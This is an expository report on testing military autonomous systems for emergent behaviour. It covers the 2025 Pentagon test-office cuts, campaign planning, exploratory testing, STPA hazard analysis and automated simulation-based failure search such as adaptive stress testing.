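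In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to at most 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He argued that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes his estimate that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

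The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract with IDA, the institute that published Porter and colleagues' report.

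Members of the House and Senate armed services committees drew on the audit in an August 2026 letter urging Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They cite a fall in authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, a larger drop than the earlier staff count implies, probably because some posts were vacant. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 projects on a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Its staff worried that the services might use that route to avoid some tests.

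The letter's signatories are critics of the policy, and the staff GAO interviewed had lost colleagues. GAO's findings concern capacity and risk, not a weapon that failed because of the cuts. Even so, the findings weaken the claim that the office lost only redundant work. According to the letter, the Pentagon had not justified the reorganisation to Congress by May 2026.

Under the manual, the Pentagon's chief AI officer issues guidance on testing AI and helps develop common test tools, but that office is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the officer's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan remained unfinished.

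The department has sped up its adoption of AI. In January 2026 Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months, and that the military must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would change its rules without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job had been to update Directive 3000.09, was less worried about the new revision because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. The Senate's draft defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

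Faster fielding could even help expose emergent behaviour, because a system in daily use encounters far more unusual combinations of conditions than a few dozen test flights can cover. But somebody would have to collect the records and compare them across services. Directive 3000.09 requires data collection after the first operational tests, but the office that directs it is the one Hegseth cut.

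## Planning a campaign: which systems together, and which questions

Even a central office with authority over every service could not test every combination of systems. Suppose the invented flight is part of a mission with twelve systems, including the crewed aircraft, the two uncrewed aircraft, a tanker, a radar aircraft and an Army missile battery. Twelve systems form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Since each system is either in a group or out of it, there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 groups with at least one member. If testers also vary five conditions, such as weather and radio quality, with three settings for each, they can test each group under 3⁵ = 243 combinations of conditions, which makes 995,085 possible tests.

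A test campaign, a planned series of test events in simulation and in the field, can cover only a small part of that. Its planners have to choose which systems to test together and what each session should try to find out.

### Why pairs are not enough

Testing only the 66 pairs misses behaviour that spreads to a third system, as Porter and colleagues warn, and behaviour that needs three systems to appear.

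Suppose the uncrewed aircraft that climbs to relay its partner's radio signal comes into view of the Army battery, whose software mistakes it for a threat. The two aircraft pass a test together because no battery is present to detect the climb. Each aircraft also passes a test with the battery because neither climbs unless its partner has lost its link. Testing the systems in pairs therefore misses the fault, which appears only when testers bring all three together.

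Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to examine all the systems that would interact on a real mission as one group. For twelve systems, that cuts the number of groups to test from 4,095 to one, but testers must still choose which interactions to provoke, because there are far more than anyone can try.

### Ranking the links

To narrow the options, Porter and colleagues suggest drawing the systems as a network, with a line for each way one system affects another. Testers label every line with how likely the interaction is, how much the mission depends on it, and how brittle it is, meaning how little it can adapt when something unusual happens. In the simplest version, testers record only whether people or machines are at each end, assuming that people adapt better.

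Porter and colleagues give no formula for combining the three labels. For illustration, the table multiplies them together for two links with invented values.

| Link | Probability per mission | Criticality (1–5) | Inflexibility (1–5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft reports to the pilot | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Returning uncrewed aircraft passes the missile battery | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 |

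The battery link ranks higher, although it is used far less often, because a mistake there could destroy an aircraft and software makes the first judgement. By the same reasoning, a long chain of rigid, critical links may deserve more attention than a short one that rarely matters and has a person in the middle.

However, a small change in one input can reorder the ranking. If the planners raise the pilot link's inflexibility from 1 to 2, its score doubles to 5.4 and it moves to the top. There is a good case for the higher value, because the pilot misread the climb at the ridge and the Patriot crews of 2003 had little time to correct their computer. People are flexible when they have time and good information, so planners should score a human link for the busiest moment of the mission.

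Experts would supply the first labels, and testers would update them as results came in, so that later programmes could reuse the map. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that network analysis is a new method whose predictions still need checking. Until they are checked, it makes sense to use the scores to decide what to look at first, but to be wary of using them to rule anything out.

### From cheap simulation to live flight

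Once testers have identified the important links, they can start running scenarios. Porter and colleagues propose doing this in three stages, each more expensive than the last. Testers first run many scenarios in a simplified simulation to find interesting cases. They then re-run those cases in a detailed simulation and use the results to choose the few worth testing live. The live tests also show whether the simulations were accurate. In a hypothetical campaign, testers might run 20,000 scenarios in the simplified simulation, 300 in the detailed one and six in live flights.

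The sequence saves time as well as money. Porter and colleagues heard from one fairly high-priority programme that its detailed simulations ran slower than real time. At that speed, nobody could explore thousands of scenarios.

Testers can make a simulation need less computing power by simplifying the systems' decisions, the world around them, or both. Porter and colleagues lean towards keeping each system's real software and simplifying the world, provided earlier tests have shown how much detail the software needs. They admit that they can still only speculate about which choice works better for finding emergent behaviour.

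Each stage can only pass on behaviour that it can produce. If the simple simulation replaces the pilot with a rule that sends help only when an aircraft reports a find, it will never produce the mistake at the ridge, and testers will have no reason to look for it in the later stages. Porter and colleagues want real people to be able to join the simulations because nobody has a validated model of how people decide. Planners can also send the detailed simulation a few randomly chosen cases that looked ordinary in the simple one. If something odd happens in one of them, the simple simulation has left out something that matters.

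Search algorithms can help choose the cheap runs. Porter and colleagues propose gathering much of the live data at a regular joint exercise. Testers also have to restart the sequence from time to time, because a new system can behave as expected and still cause odd behaviour in older ones.

### How software testers explore

Once the systems are chosen, testers still have to decide what to do with them in each session. Software testers have the most experience of running sessions without steps written in advance. They used to call this "ad hoc" testing, but the name suggested careless work. In *Exploratory Testing Explained*, James Bach (2003) recounts how a group of them switched in the early 1990s to "exploratory", a term Cem Kaner was the first to publish.

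For years, practitioners defined exploratory testing as designing tests, running them and learning from them at the same time. According to the testing website DevelopSense, some of them met in 2006 to improve that definition, and Kaner wrote up their ideas. His definition emphasises the "personal freedom and responsibility of the individual tester" to keep making the work more valuable.

That freedom makes the work hard to manage. Jonathan Bach (2000), in *Session-Based Test Management*, describes testers who said nothing about their work until asked, so their manager had to piece together what they had done. Jonathan and James Bach wanted orderly reports that did not get in the way of lucky discoveries. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, summarise the resulting method. Each session has a time limit and a charter,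 which is a short written mission stating what to explore, what means to use and what to find out. The tester keeps notes and goes through them in a debrief with the test lead, who accepts the report and gives feedback. A software tool adds up how testers spent their time across all the sessions.

Three experiments have compared exploratory testing with testing from test cases, which are written instructions that specify the steps and the expected result. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes the first, which the two published with Casper Lassenius in 2007. They gave 79 master's students a text editor with its own faults and others that the researchers had planted. Each student spent 90 minutes testing one set of features by exploring and 90 minutes testing another with test cases written in advance.

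The students found an average of 7.04 defects by exploring and 6.37 with test cases, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.088). They had spent about seven hours writing the test cases. Including that time, they found about 0.75 defects an hour with test cases, compared with about 4.7 by exploring. The test cases also led to twice as many false reports.

Students had complained about the time limit, so Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the experiment with 51 students and no limit. Again, the two methods found similar numbers of defects, but exploratory testing took less effort and produced fewer false reports.

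Afzal and colleagues found a much larger gap. Each of their 46 students and 24 professionals used only one method, in one 90-minute session. Those who explored found an average of 8.34 defects, while those who used test cases found 1.83. But the test-case group also had to write its cases within the 90 minutes, which probably explains much of the difference. Together, the experiments are good evidence that exploration finds more defects per hour of work, but little evidence that it finds more than well-prepared test cases given the same execution time.

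Afzal and colleagues also counted how many inputs or actions had to coincide to trigger each defect, which bears more directly on emergent behaviour. Three or more were needed for 30 of the defects found by exploring (10%) and 2 of those found with test cases (3%). People writing test cases under time pressure seem to have stuck to simple situations.

Some practitioners dispute the value of such comparisons. DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency* finds serious problems with the 2007 study and objects that writers on exploratory testing commonly treat it as a technique. Afzal and colleagues partly avoid this objection because they told both groups to use the same techniques, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range. The groups differed in when they designed the tests.

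None of the experiments involved anything like a weapon. A text editor has a manual that describes correct behaviour, one person can test it alone, and a crash wastes only a few seconds. The testers of the pincer need a crew, a range and a safety plan, and may be unable to recreate what they saw. Exploration may therefore save less effort here, because preparing a sortie takes a lot of work even when nobody writes test cases. The comparison applies best to simulators, where testers can restart a scenario in moments.

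### An early proposal for military systems

In 2009, Weiss, Roberts and Cross of the Georgia Tech Research Institute proposed a similar approach for groups of uncrewed vehicles in *The System Engineering and Test (TSET) Approach for Unprecedented Systems*. They pointed out that uncrewed aircraft from one contractor had never collaborated autonomously with uncrewed boats from another, and that nobody knew how the two would perform together. Tests against a list of requirements could not answer that question. The three engineers called for campaigns of "discovery experiments", in which testers, developers and users would try out systems together from an early stage, against opponents free to do as they liked. The experiments would begin in simulation and continue with real hardware.

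Weiss and colleagues' main example is the Predator drone. Testers judged it neither operationally effective nor suitable, yet it was an immediate success with the military because it could send back live video. Weiss and colleagues argue that earlier experiments could have prevented many of its initial faults, which is plausible but hard to check. The example mostly concerns a benefit that the requirements had overlooked, and Weiss and colleagues were looking for new capabilities at least as much as for hazards.

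PATFrame (Prescriptive and Adaptive Testing Framework) was a research project from about the same period, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It aimed to give people who test groups of uncrewed systems a software tool for revising their plans as results came in. The project addressed a practical obstacle to exploration on a military range, where changing the next day's test may mean rebooking aircraft, airspace and crews.

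### From an unsafe command to a charter

A charter such as "explore how the team behaves" gives a tester almost nowhere to start. Hazard analysis can supply a more specific starting point. Nancy Leveson's *STPA Handbook* presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding the causes of accidents that treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask how a command could lead to harm even if every part works. The Department of Defense recommends STPA in its September 2025 guidebook and sets out four steps, which can be applied to the invented flight.

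First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is an undetected radar that later guides a missile to a friendly aircraft. The corresponding hazard is that the pilot believes somebody is searching an area when nobody is.

Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and which information comes back. The pilot assigns each uncrewed aircraft an area. Each aircraft chooses its own route and sends back its position and anything it finds. The two aircraft also relay radio signals for each other without the pilot's input.

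In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four categories of answer, shown here for the pilot's command to move an aircraft to a new area or task.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example from the invented flight |
|---|---|
| The pilot does not give it | An aircraft stops searching, and the pilot sends no replacement |
| The pilot gives it when it causes a hazard | The pilot moves an aircraft off ground that no other aircraft is searching |
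| The timing or order is wrong | The pilot moves an aircraft before its replacement arrives |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The pilot keeps an aircraft on relay duty after the radio link has recovered |

Finally, they ask why anyone would give such a command. A pilot might move an aircraft off uncovered ground because the display is out of date or another aircraft's behaviour is misleading. The second reason points analysts towards the mistake at the ridge. They might never guess that pilots read a climb as a sign of a find, but they can write a charter to explore how pilots interpret unexplained movements. A tester who then watches several pilots has a reasonable chance of noticing the habit.

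The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team of experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety reviews, but not its flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For example, some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control safely to a person might have been unsafe.

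This is impressive for a method that needs no flying. But any fresh group of experts might have found some of the 50 issues, and the case study had no comparison group using another method. The guidebook warns that the quality of an analysis varies widely with the people doing it. It also notes that STPA does not directly estimate how likely or severe a hazard is, so planners still need something like the link scores to decide which charter comes first.

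Ordinary STPA examines commands one at a time, which works poorly for teams. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin extends it to teams whose members share control and change roles, by having analysts look for unsafe combinations of actions. In the invented flight, the pilot calls one aircraft away just as the other leaves its own search to relay a signal. Each action is reasonable, but together they stop the search.

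Norwegian defence researchers tried a related extension with real operators. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, studied a five-day course in which trainees controlled up to three drones, first in a simulator and then in flight. The trainees alternated between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. When they swapped roles, they sometimes could not tell whether an instruction was an order or a suggestion from a colleague. Frequent alerts such as "new detection" made them miss other information or respond late. They were also unsure which sensor a drone would favour and whether it would continue a task.

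Each of these problems would make a good charter. They are not evidence that STPA can predict problems, because the researchers used it after seeing trainees struggle, to organise what they had observed. The researchers also caution that their simulator lacked the emotional stress and real time pressure of live operations, so a team that coordinates well in simulation may not do so in the air.

### Starting from the machine's output

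STPA starts from commands, but failures may also start with the information a machine gives a person. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a framework for finding such failures during design. Analysts draw the human's and the machine's activities side by side, as two cycles of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. They mark each point where information passes between the two, apply a general list of possible failures, adapt the list to the system, and trace each failure's causes and effects.

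The list has two parts. In the first, analysts ask whether people intend to use the output as the designers meant, or to misuse, abuse or ignore it. In the second, they ask how often the machine's output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in input causes a large change in output. They also ask how the machine handles and reports uncertainty, and how well it performs near the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

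Larwood and colleagues consider an imaginary AI that recommends landing orders to air traffic controllers. If controllers repeatedly cannot understand its recommendations in time, some may start ignoring the AI, while others may start accepting its advice without understanding it.

This framework is a useful addition to STPA because it directs attention to how people change with experience. For the invented flight, it might suggest a charter about an uncrewed aircraft whose estimate of a radar's position jumps every few seconds. One pilot might stop reading the estimates, while another responds to each new one. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they have no fixed method for tracing the effects of a failure. Their example is also imaginary, so it shows how to use the framework but not how many real problems it would find.

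### Can analysis lead to surprises nobody imagined?

An obvious objection is that analysts draw the diagram from what they already know, so a charter based on it should lead only to problems that somebody could have imagined. If they leave the Army battery out of the control structure, even careful work in the later steps won't produce a charter about it.

The objection is partly right, but a systematic list is more useful than it implies. People often miss problems they could have imagined because nobody asked them the right question. The second Patriot shootdown fits one of STPA's categories quite well, since the order to make launchers ready was dangerous when the system was in automatic mode and had already classified a track as hostile. An analyst in 2002 who considered that order under each mode might have noticed the danger, although this is easy to say with hindsight, and the analyst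 would have had to pick it out from a long list of other possibilities.

A charter also sets where a session starts, but leaves the tester free to go elsewhere. A tester who does so may notice something outside the charter, such as the uncrewed aircraft crossing in front of the pilot on its way home. Analysis works well for identifying harmful outcomes and exploration for finding unexpected ways they can happen, but neither is reliable when the harm involves something missing from the diagram. A campaign therefore also needs sessions that do not start from the diagram. After each surprise, testers can check whether the diagram contains every link involved. If a link is missing, they should add it and repeat the analysis around it.

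### A sample charter and a division of effort

Itkonen and Mäntylä gave their students a charter that listed the features to test, the user's point of view to adopt, questions to consider and some practical advice, but no tests. The students wrote their notes on the same document. A charter for the invented flight can follow that pattern, with a few additions for a team in a simulator. All its numbers are invented.

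| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Mission | Explore how a pilot reassigns two uncrewed aircraft when one moves unexpectedly or loses its link, using the crew simulator, to find out when ground goes unsearched without the pilot knowing |
| Origin | Unsafe command: the pilot moves an aircraft off ground that no other aircraft is searching |
| People and equipment | One pilot with at least ten simulated sorties on this team, one tester, one engineer; current flight software |
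| Starting point | One aircraft is behind a ridge and loses its link after four minutes |
| Things to vary | Length of the link loss, shape of the ground, the pilot's other work, whether the display explains a climb |
| Warning signs | Ground unsearched for more than 60 seconds; aircraft within 500 m of each other; the pilot is surprised, or describes a situation that differs from the recording |
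| Rules | Do not explain the aircraft's behaviour to the pilot during a run; after something odd, repeat the run before changing anything |
| Time | 90 minutes: 15 to set up, 55 to fly, 20 to debrief |
| Records | Timed notes, software version, simulator settings, screen and voice recordings |
| Debrief | What happened, what remains unexplained, how much time went on matters outside the charter, what to explore next |

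The test needs an experienced pilot because a newcomer has not yet formed the habit that causes the trouble. The tester should wait until after a run to ask what the pilot believed was happening, since asking during the run could prompt the pilot to check.

For a first campaign, a reasonable split is two planned sessions, with charters from the hazard analysis, for every free one. A free session still has a time limit, notes and a debrief, but its mission is broad, such as "fly the search in whatever way seems natural and follow up anything odd". Operators who took no part in the analysis are the best people to fly it, because they are less likely to share the analysts' assumptions. The ratio is a matter of judgement, and planners should adjust it as results come in. If free sessions keep revealing behaviour that involves links missing from the diagram, planners should give them more time.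 If they mostly rediscover known problems, planners can move some of that time to charters not yet run.

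## Automated search for failures in simulation

A crew in a simulator can fly only a handful of sorties in a 90-minute session. If nobody has to sit at the controls, software can run thousands overnight and use the results of earlier runs to choose each new one. That makes automated search a form of exploratory testing, but somebody has to define in advance what counts as a bad result.

### The search problem

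To set up a search, testers need a simulator, a list of conditions to vary, a score and a limit on the number of runs. In the simplest version, a scenario is a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) that stay fixed during the run, such as the wind speed, the height of a ridge and the length of a radio failure. The simulator plays out the scenario and returns a score, y = f(x), that measures how badly things went. For the near miss in the invented flight, a natural score is the closest distance between an uncrewed aircraft and the crewed one. Nobody has a formula for f, so the only way to learn a scenario's score is to simulate it. If the limit is N runs, the software has to pick the N scenarios that will reveal the most trouble.

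In a harder version, the software chooses a whole sequence of disturbances, one for each time step of the simulation. A disturbance might be a gust or another aircraft turning towards the system. If one of ten disturbances can occur each second, a one-minute encounter has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences.

Many simulators also include chance, so two runs of the same scenario can end differently.

### Random sampling and its rivals

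The obvious way to use the available simulation runs is to draw scenarios at random. If one in 10,000 possible scenarios leads to a failure, the formula used earlier for the near miss shows that a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29,956 runs. If each run took three minutes (an invented figure), one computer would need about two months.

Random sampling still has advantages over adaptive search. It works no matter how irregularly the score varies, and if testers sample scenarios as often as they expect them in service, the share of runs that fail estimates the failure rate. The share from an adaptive search doesn't estimate that rate, because the search concentrates on scenarios where the system is likely to fail.

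Software testers often use a covering array instead, a table of tests in which every combination of up to a chosen number of settings appears at least once. Five conditions with three settings each have 243 combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests include every pair of settings. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, point out that the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of conditions. But a covering array for pairs can miss a failure that needs three settings at once. Testers also have to divide continuous quantities such as wind speed into a few levels, so they may miss a hazard between two levels.

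An adaptive search uses the scores so far to decide where to look next. If one scenario brings two aircraft within 600 m of each other, similar scenarios may bring them closer. This works only when the scores change as scenarios get closer to a failure. If the aircraft stay 2 km apart in every run until the one in which they collide, the earlier scores are no help in choosing the next scenario, and the search will do no better than chance. Lanus and colleagues add that an adaptive search may find the best settings in fewer tests, but testers then need physical laws or past experience to support any claim about the scenarios they skipped.

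### Breeding faults

Automated search for failures goes back at least to 1993. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) describe work at the US Naval Research Laboratory that used a genetic algorithm to find combinations of faults that made a simulated autonomous vehicle's controller do something noteworthy. A genetic algorithm starts with a batch of random fault combinations, keeps those that provoked the most interesting behaviour, and mixes and slightly alters them to make the next batch.

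In *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, Davies, McMaster and Stark at the Navy's aircraft test centre in Patuxent River turned to the same technique to test software like the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems meant to help pilots in combat. They saw no rigorous way to test such systems at the time.

Engineers still use genetic algorithms to choose which faults to inject. One tool, which its developers demonstrated in 2026 on an Army-related simulation, intercepts data inside autonomy software, alters it and passes it on, while a genetic algorithm searches scenarios and faults together. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends a related practice called failure path testing. Testers supply invalid inputs, break network links or exhaust a computer's memory to see whether the system recovers, and they repeat these tests whenever the code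 changes.

### Searching for sharp changes

A basic genetic algorithm can need many runs because it does not model how the score depends on the scenario. Later methods use fewer runs by fitting a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the simulation that takes little compute and predicts the scores of scenarios that have not been run.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) on this principle, to help test ranges choose the few live tests they can afford. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a search for performance boundaries, where a slight change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome.

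1. The test engineer lists the conditions to vary and the scores to record.
2. The tool runs some scenarios and fits a surrogate to the results. The 2017 version uses a Gaussian process, which draws a smooth curve or surface through the known scores and becomes less certain further away from them.
3. For scenarios it has not run, the surrogate predicts the score, how steeply the score changes nearby, and how uncertain the prediction is.
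4. The tool multiplies steepness by uncertainty, with adjustable settings for the balance between them. It runs the scenario with the highest result and refits the surrogate.
5. When the budget is spent, the tool groups runs with similar outcomes and picks out neighbouring scenarios that fall into different groups.

If the tool chose runs by steepness alone, it would keep sampling the first cliff it found, whereas choosing them by uncertainty alone would eventually spread them evenly.

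Mullins and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to cross a 2 km area to a goal and then reach a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 m wide, could move east or north, so the search had six numbers to vary. They also measured the tool's efficiency on mathematical functions whose boundaries they knew. On a function with two inputs, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half as many samples as Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way of spreading samples evenly. It needed far more samples with a third input, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not remove this problem.

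### One step of the search

An example with invented figures shows how the tool chooses. Suppose testers want to know how the length of a radio failure affects how close a returning uncrewed aircraft comes to the crewed one. They have simulated failures of 10, 40, 60 and 120 seconds, and the closest distances were 2,400, 2,300, 600 and 480 m.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this surrogate uses straight lines between neighbouring runs, and its uncertainty grows by 10 m for every second between a candidate and the nearest run. A Gaussian process would fit a curve and calculate the uncertainty from the data. The table compares the three candidates halfway between existing runs.

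| Length of radio failure | Predicted closest distance | Steepness (metres per second) | Uncertainty | Steepness × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 2,350 m | 3.3 | 150 m | 500 |
| 50 s | 1,450 m | 85 | 100 m | 8,500 |
| 90 s | 540 m | 2 | 300 m | 600 |

The search therefore runs the 50-second scenario. If the closest distance is 650 m, most of the drop must lie between 40 and 50 seconds. The same calculation gives 8,250 for a 45-second failure and 250 for a 55-second one, so the search tries 45 seconds next. A few more steps would narrow the drop to a second or two, and engineers might discover that an aircraft abandons its task and takes the shortest way home after 44 seconds without a link.

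A search for the worst outcome would have tried 90 seconds instead. If the software subtracts the uncertainty from each prediction, the closest distance could be as little as 2,200 m at 25 seconds, 1,350 m at 50 seconds and 240 m at 90 seconds. This search might find a closer pass, but it would take longer to find the setting that causes the problem.

### When the same scenario ends differently

Boundaries are harder to find when chance affects the outcome. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added ocean currents and a drifting navigation system to the underwater simulation. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely once, failed its mission but stayed safe once, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule once. In tests on artificial functions with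 the same kind of noise, the search lost its advantage as the noise grew, until it was just spreading its runs evenly.

Their remedy was to look for boundaries in continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, instead of in pass-fail results. These boundaries remained even when navigation was so poor that the vehicle consistently missed its target. They were also more useful for finding unexpected behaviour. In a pair of neighbouring runs chosen by distance, the vehicle made different decisions about when to turn back, whereas in a pair on the pass-fail boundary it behaved the same way both times and happened to touch a forbidden area in one.

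The laboratory installed RAPT at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, and similar methods have since appeared in official guidance and commercial products. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends automated outlier search and boundary testing, which it describes as effective even when testers do not fully understand the AI inside a system. OptTek's *Continuous Test & Evaluation for AI-Powered Fire Control* advertises adaptive sampling that uses few runs to map where an AI missile-defence agent's chance of a kill crosses 50%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the use of boundary search is sensible because commanders need to know where a defence stops being reliable.

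### Searching for the likeliest failure

RAPT varies conditions that testers set before the run, but many accidents depend on when things happen during it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for damaging sequences of events. They observe that almost any system fails if the world is hostile enough. For instance, no driver could avoid an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

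Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t, xₜ the disturbance at that step, and p(xₜ | sₜ) the probability of that disturbance in that state. Among all the sequences that end in failure, the search tries to find the one with the largest product

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

To do this, Lee and colleagues train a reinforcement learning agent to act as an adversary. The agent chooses the disturbances, and its reward R depends on what happens:

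- R = R_E if the run ends in a failure;
- R = −d if the run ends without one;
- R = log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

The miss distance d measures how close the run came to a failure, so the agent can tell a near miss from a safe flight. R_E is a non-negative constant, usually zero according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. An agent that maximises its total reward therefore also maximises the product of the probabilities, provided that reaching a failure always gives more reward than missing one.

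A three-step example with invented probabilities shows why that condition matters. A failure after three mildly unusual disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, earns 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9. A failure after two ordinary disturbances, each with a probability of 0.5, and a rare gust with a probability of 0.0001 earns −10.6, so the agent correctly favours the first sequence. Three ordinary disturbances that leave the aircraft 300 m short of a collision earn −2.1 − 300 = −302.1, which gives the agent a strong incentive to keep looking for a collision. But if the tester enters the distance in kilometres, the same miss earns −2.4, which is higher than the reward for either failure. The agent would then settle on a safe flight, and the tester might conclude that there were no failures to find.

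The 2018 version chooses disturbances by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried. On each run it follows branches that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for those it has seldom visited. It then adds a new branch, finishes the run with random disturbances, and updates its reward estimates along the path. The search sets only the seeds, which determine the simulator's random draws, and receives only how likely each step was, how close the run came to failure and whether a failure occurred. It therefore needs no access to the simulator's internal workings. Anyone with the same simulator and seeds can replay a failure exactly.

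### Near collisions in simulated air traffic

Lee and colleagues used the method while helping to validate ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system and supplied the prototypes as closed software. The researchers searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

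The researchers drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic, and the search found a near collision in 18 of them. In a separate comparison using the same kind of encounter, random simulation found none in the same computing time. Several of the near collisions came from bad timing. For example, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before one pilot reacted to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft.

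With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and some of these had a cause that tests with two aircraft could not have revealed. ACAS X units exchange messages in pairs to agree which aircraft will climb and which will descend. In a group of three, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In these cases, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they kept closing without separating in height. The developers already knew about this fault and were addressing it, but finding it was still a useful check on the search, because nobody had described the fault to the software.

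The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, on the same seeds, and rewarded the agent when one failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X had a near collision. With the roles reversed, they found 39 in which only TCAS did. A programme could use the same comparison to find what a software update has made worse.

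These counts do not measure the danger in service, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble. Some of the positions in the comparison with TCAS may not be reachable in real flight. The simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, and the simulated sensors had no noise. The simulator also left out the effect of ACAS X's warnings about nearby traffic, which pilots receive before any instruction to manoeuvre and which make sudden turns or climbs less likely. The search found no near collision in 82 two-aircraft encounters, but the researchers could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it.

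Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* uses it to test the software that predicts an airliner's path. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaces tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances, and reports that this method found more likely failures with less effort than tree search.

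These are all civil applications. The method needs a probability for every disturbance, and the ACAS X researchers had a model based on many radar records. Testers of the invented flight would need comparable figures for how often an enemy jams a radio or a pilot flies forward to watch an attack, and those would be much harder to obtain. If they guessed the probabilities, the search would return the failure that is most likely according to those guesses.

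### Searching for rare extremes

This difficulty is acute for defence planners when they simulate weapons and tactics that do not exist yet. *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024), printed in the *Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation* in April 2026, offers them a method called LANTERN. The paper defines emergent behaviour as rare, extreme events in a simulation's results.

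This definition gives software something to look for, but it differs from Porter and colleagues' definition. Under it, an engine that fails at one odd altitude could count as emergent, even though the failure involves no interaction between systems. The misleading climb at the ridge would not count if the measured result stayed within its normal range. The article treats rare extremes only as clues for analysts to investigate, which seems right.

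An extreme result can be rare because it occurs in a tiny part of the range of conditions, or because it occurs only occasionally under conditions that usually produce an ordinary result. LANTERN has a different search for each case. Both use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a surrogate model and chooses the next run where an extreme value looks most promising, much as 90 seconds was chosen in the worked example. Analysts begin with a broad spread of runs, use the searches to test their ideas about what might be missing, and revise those ideas after each round.

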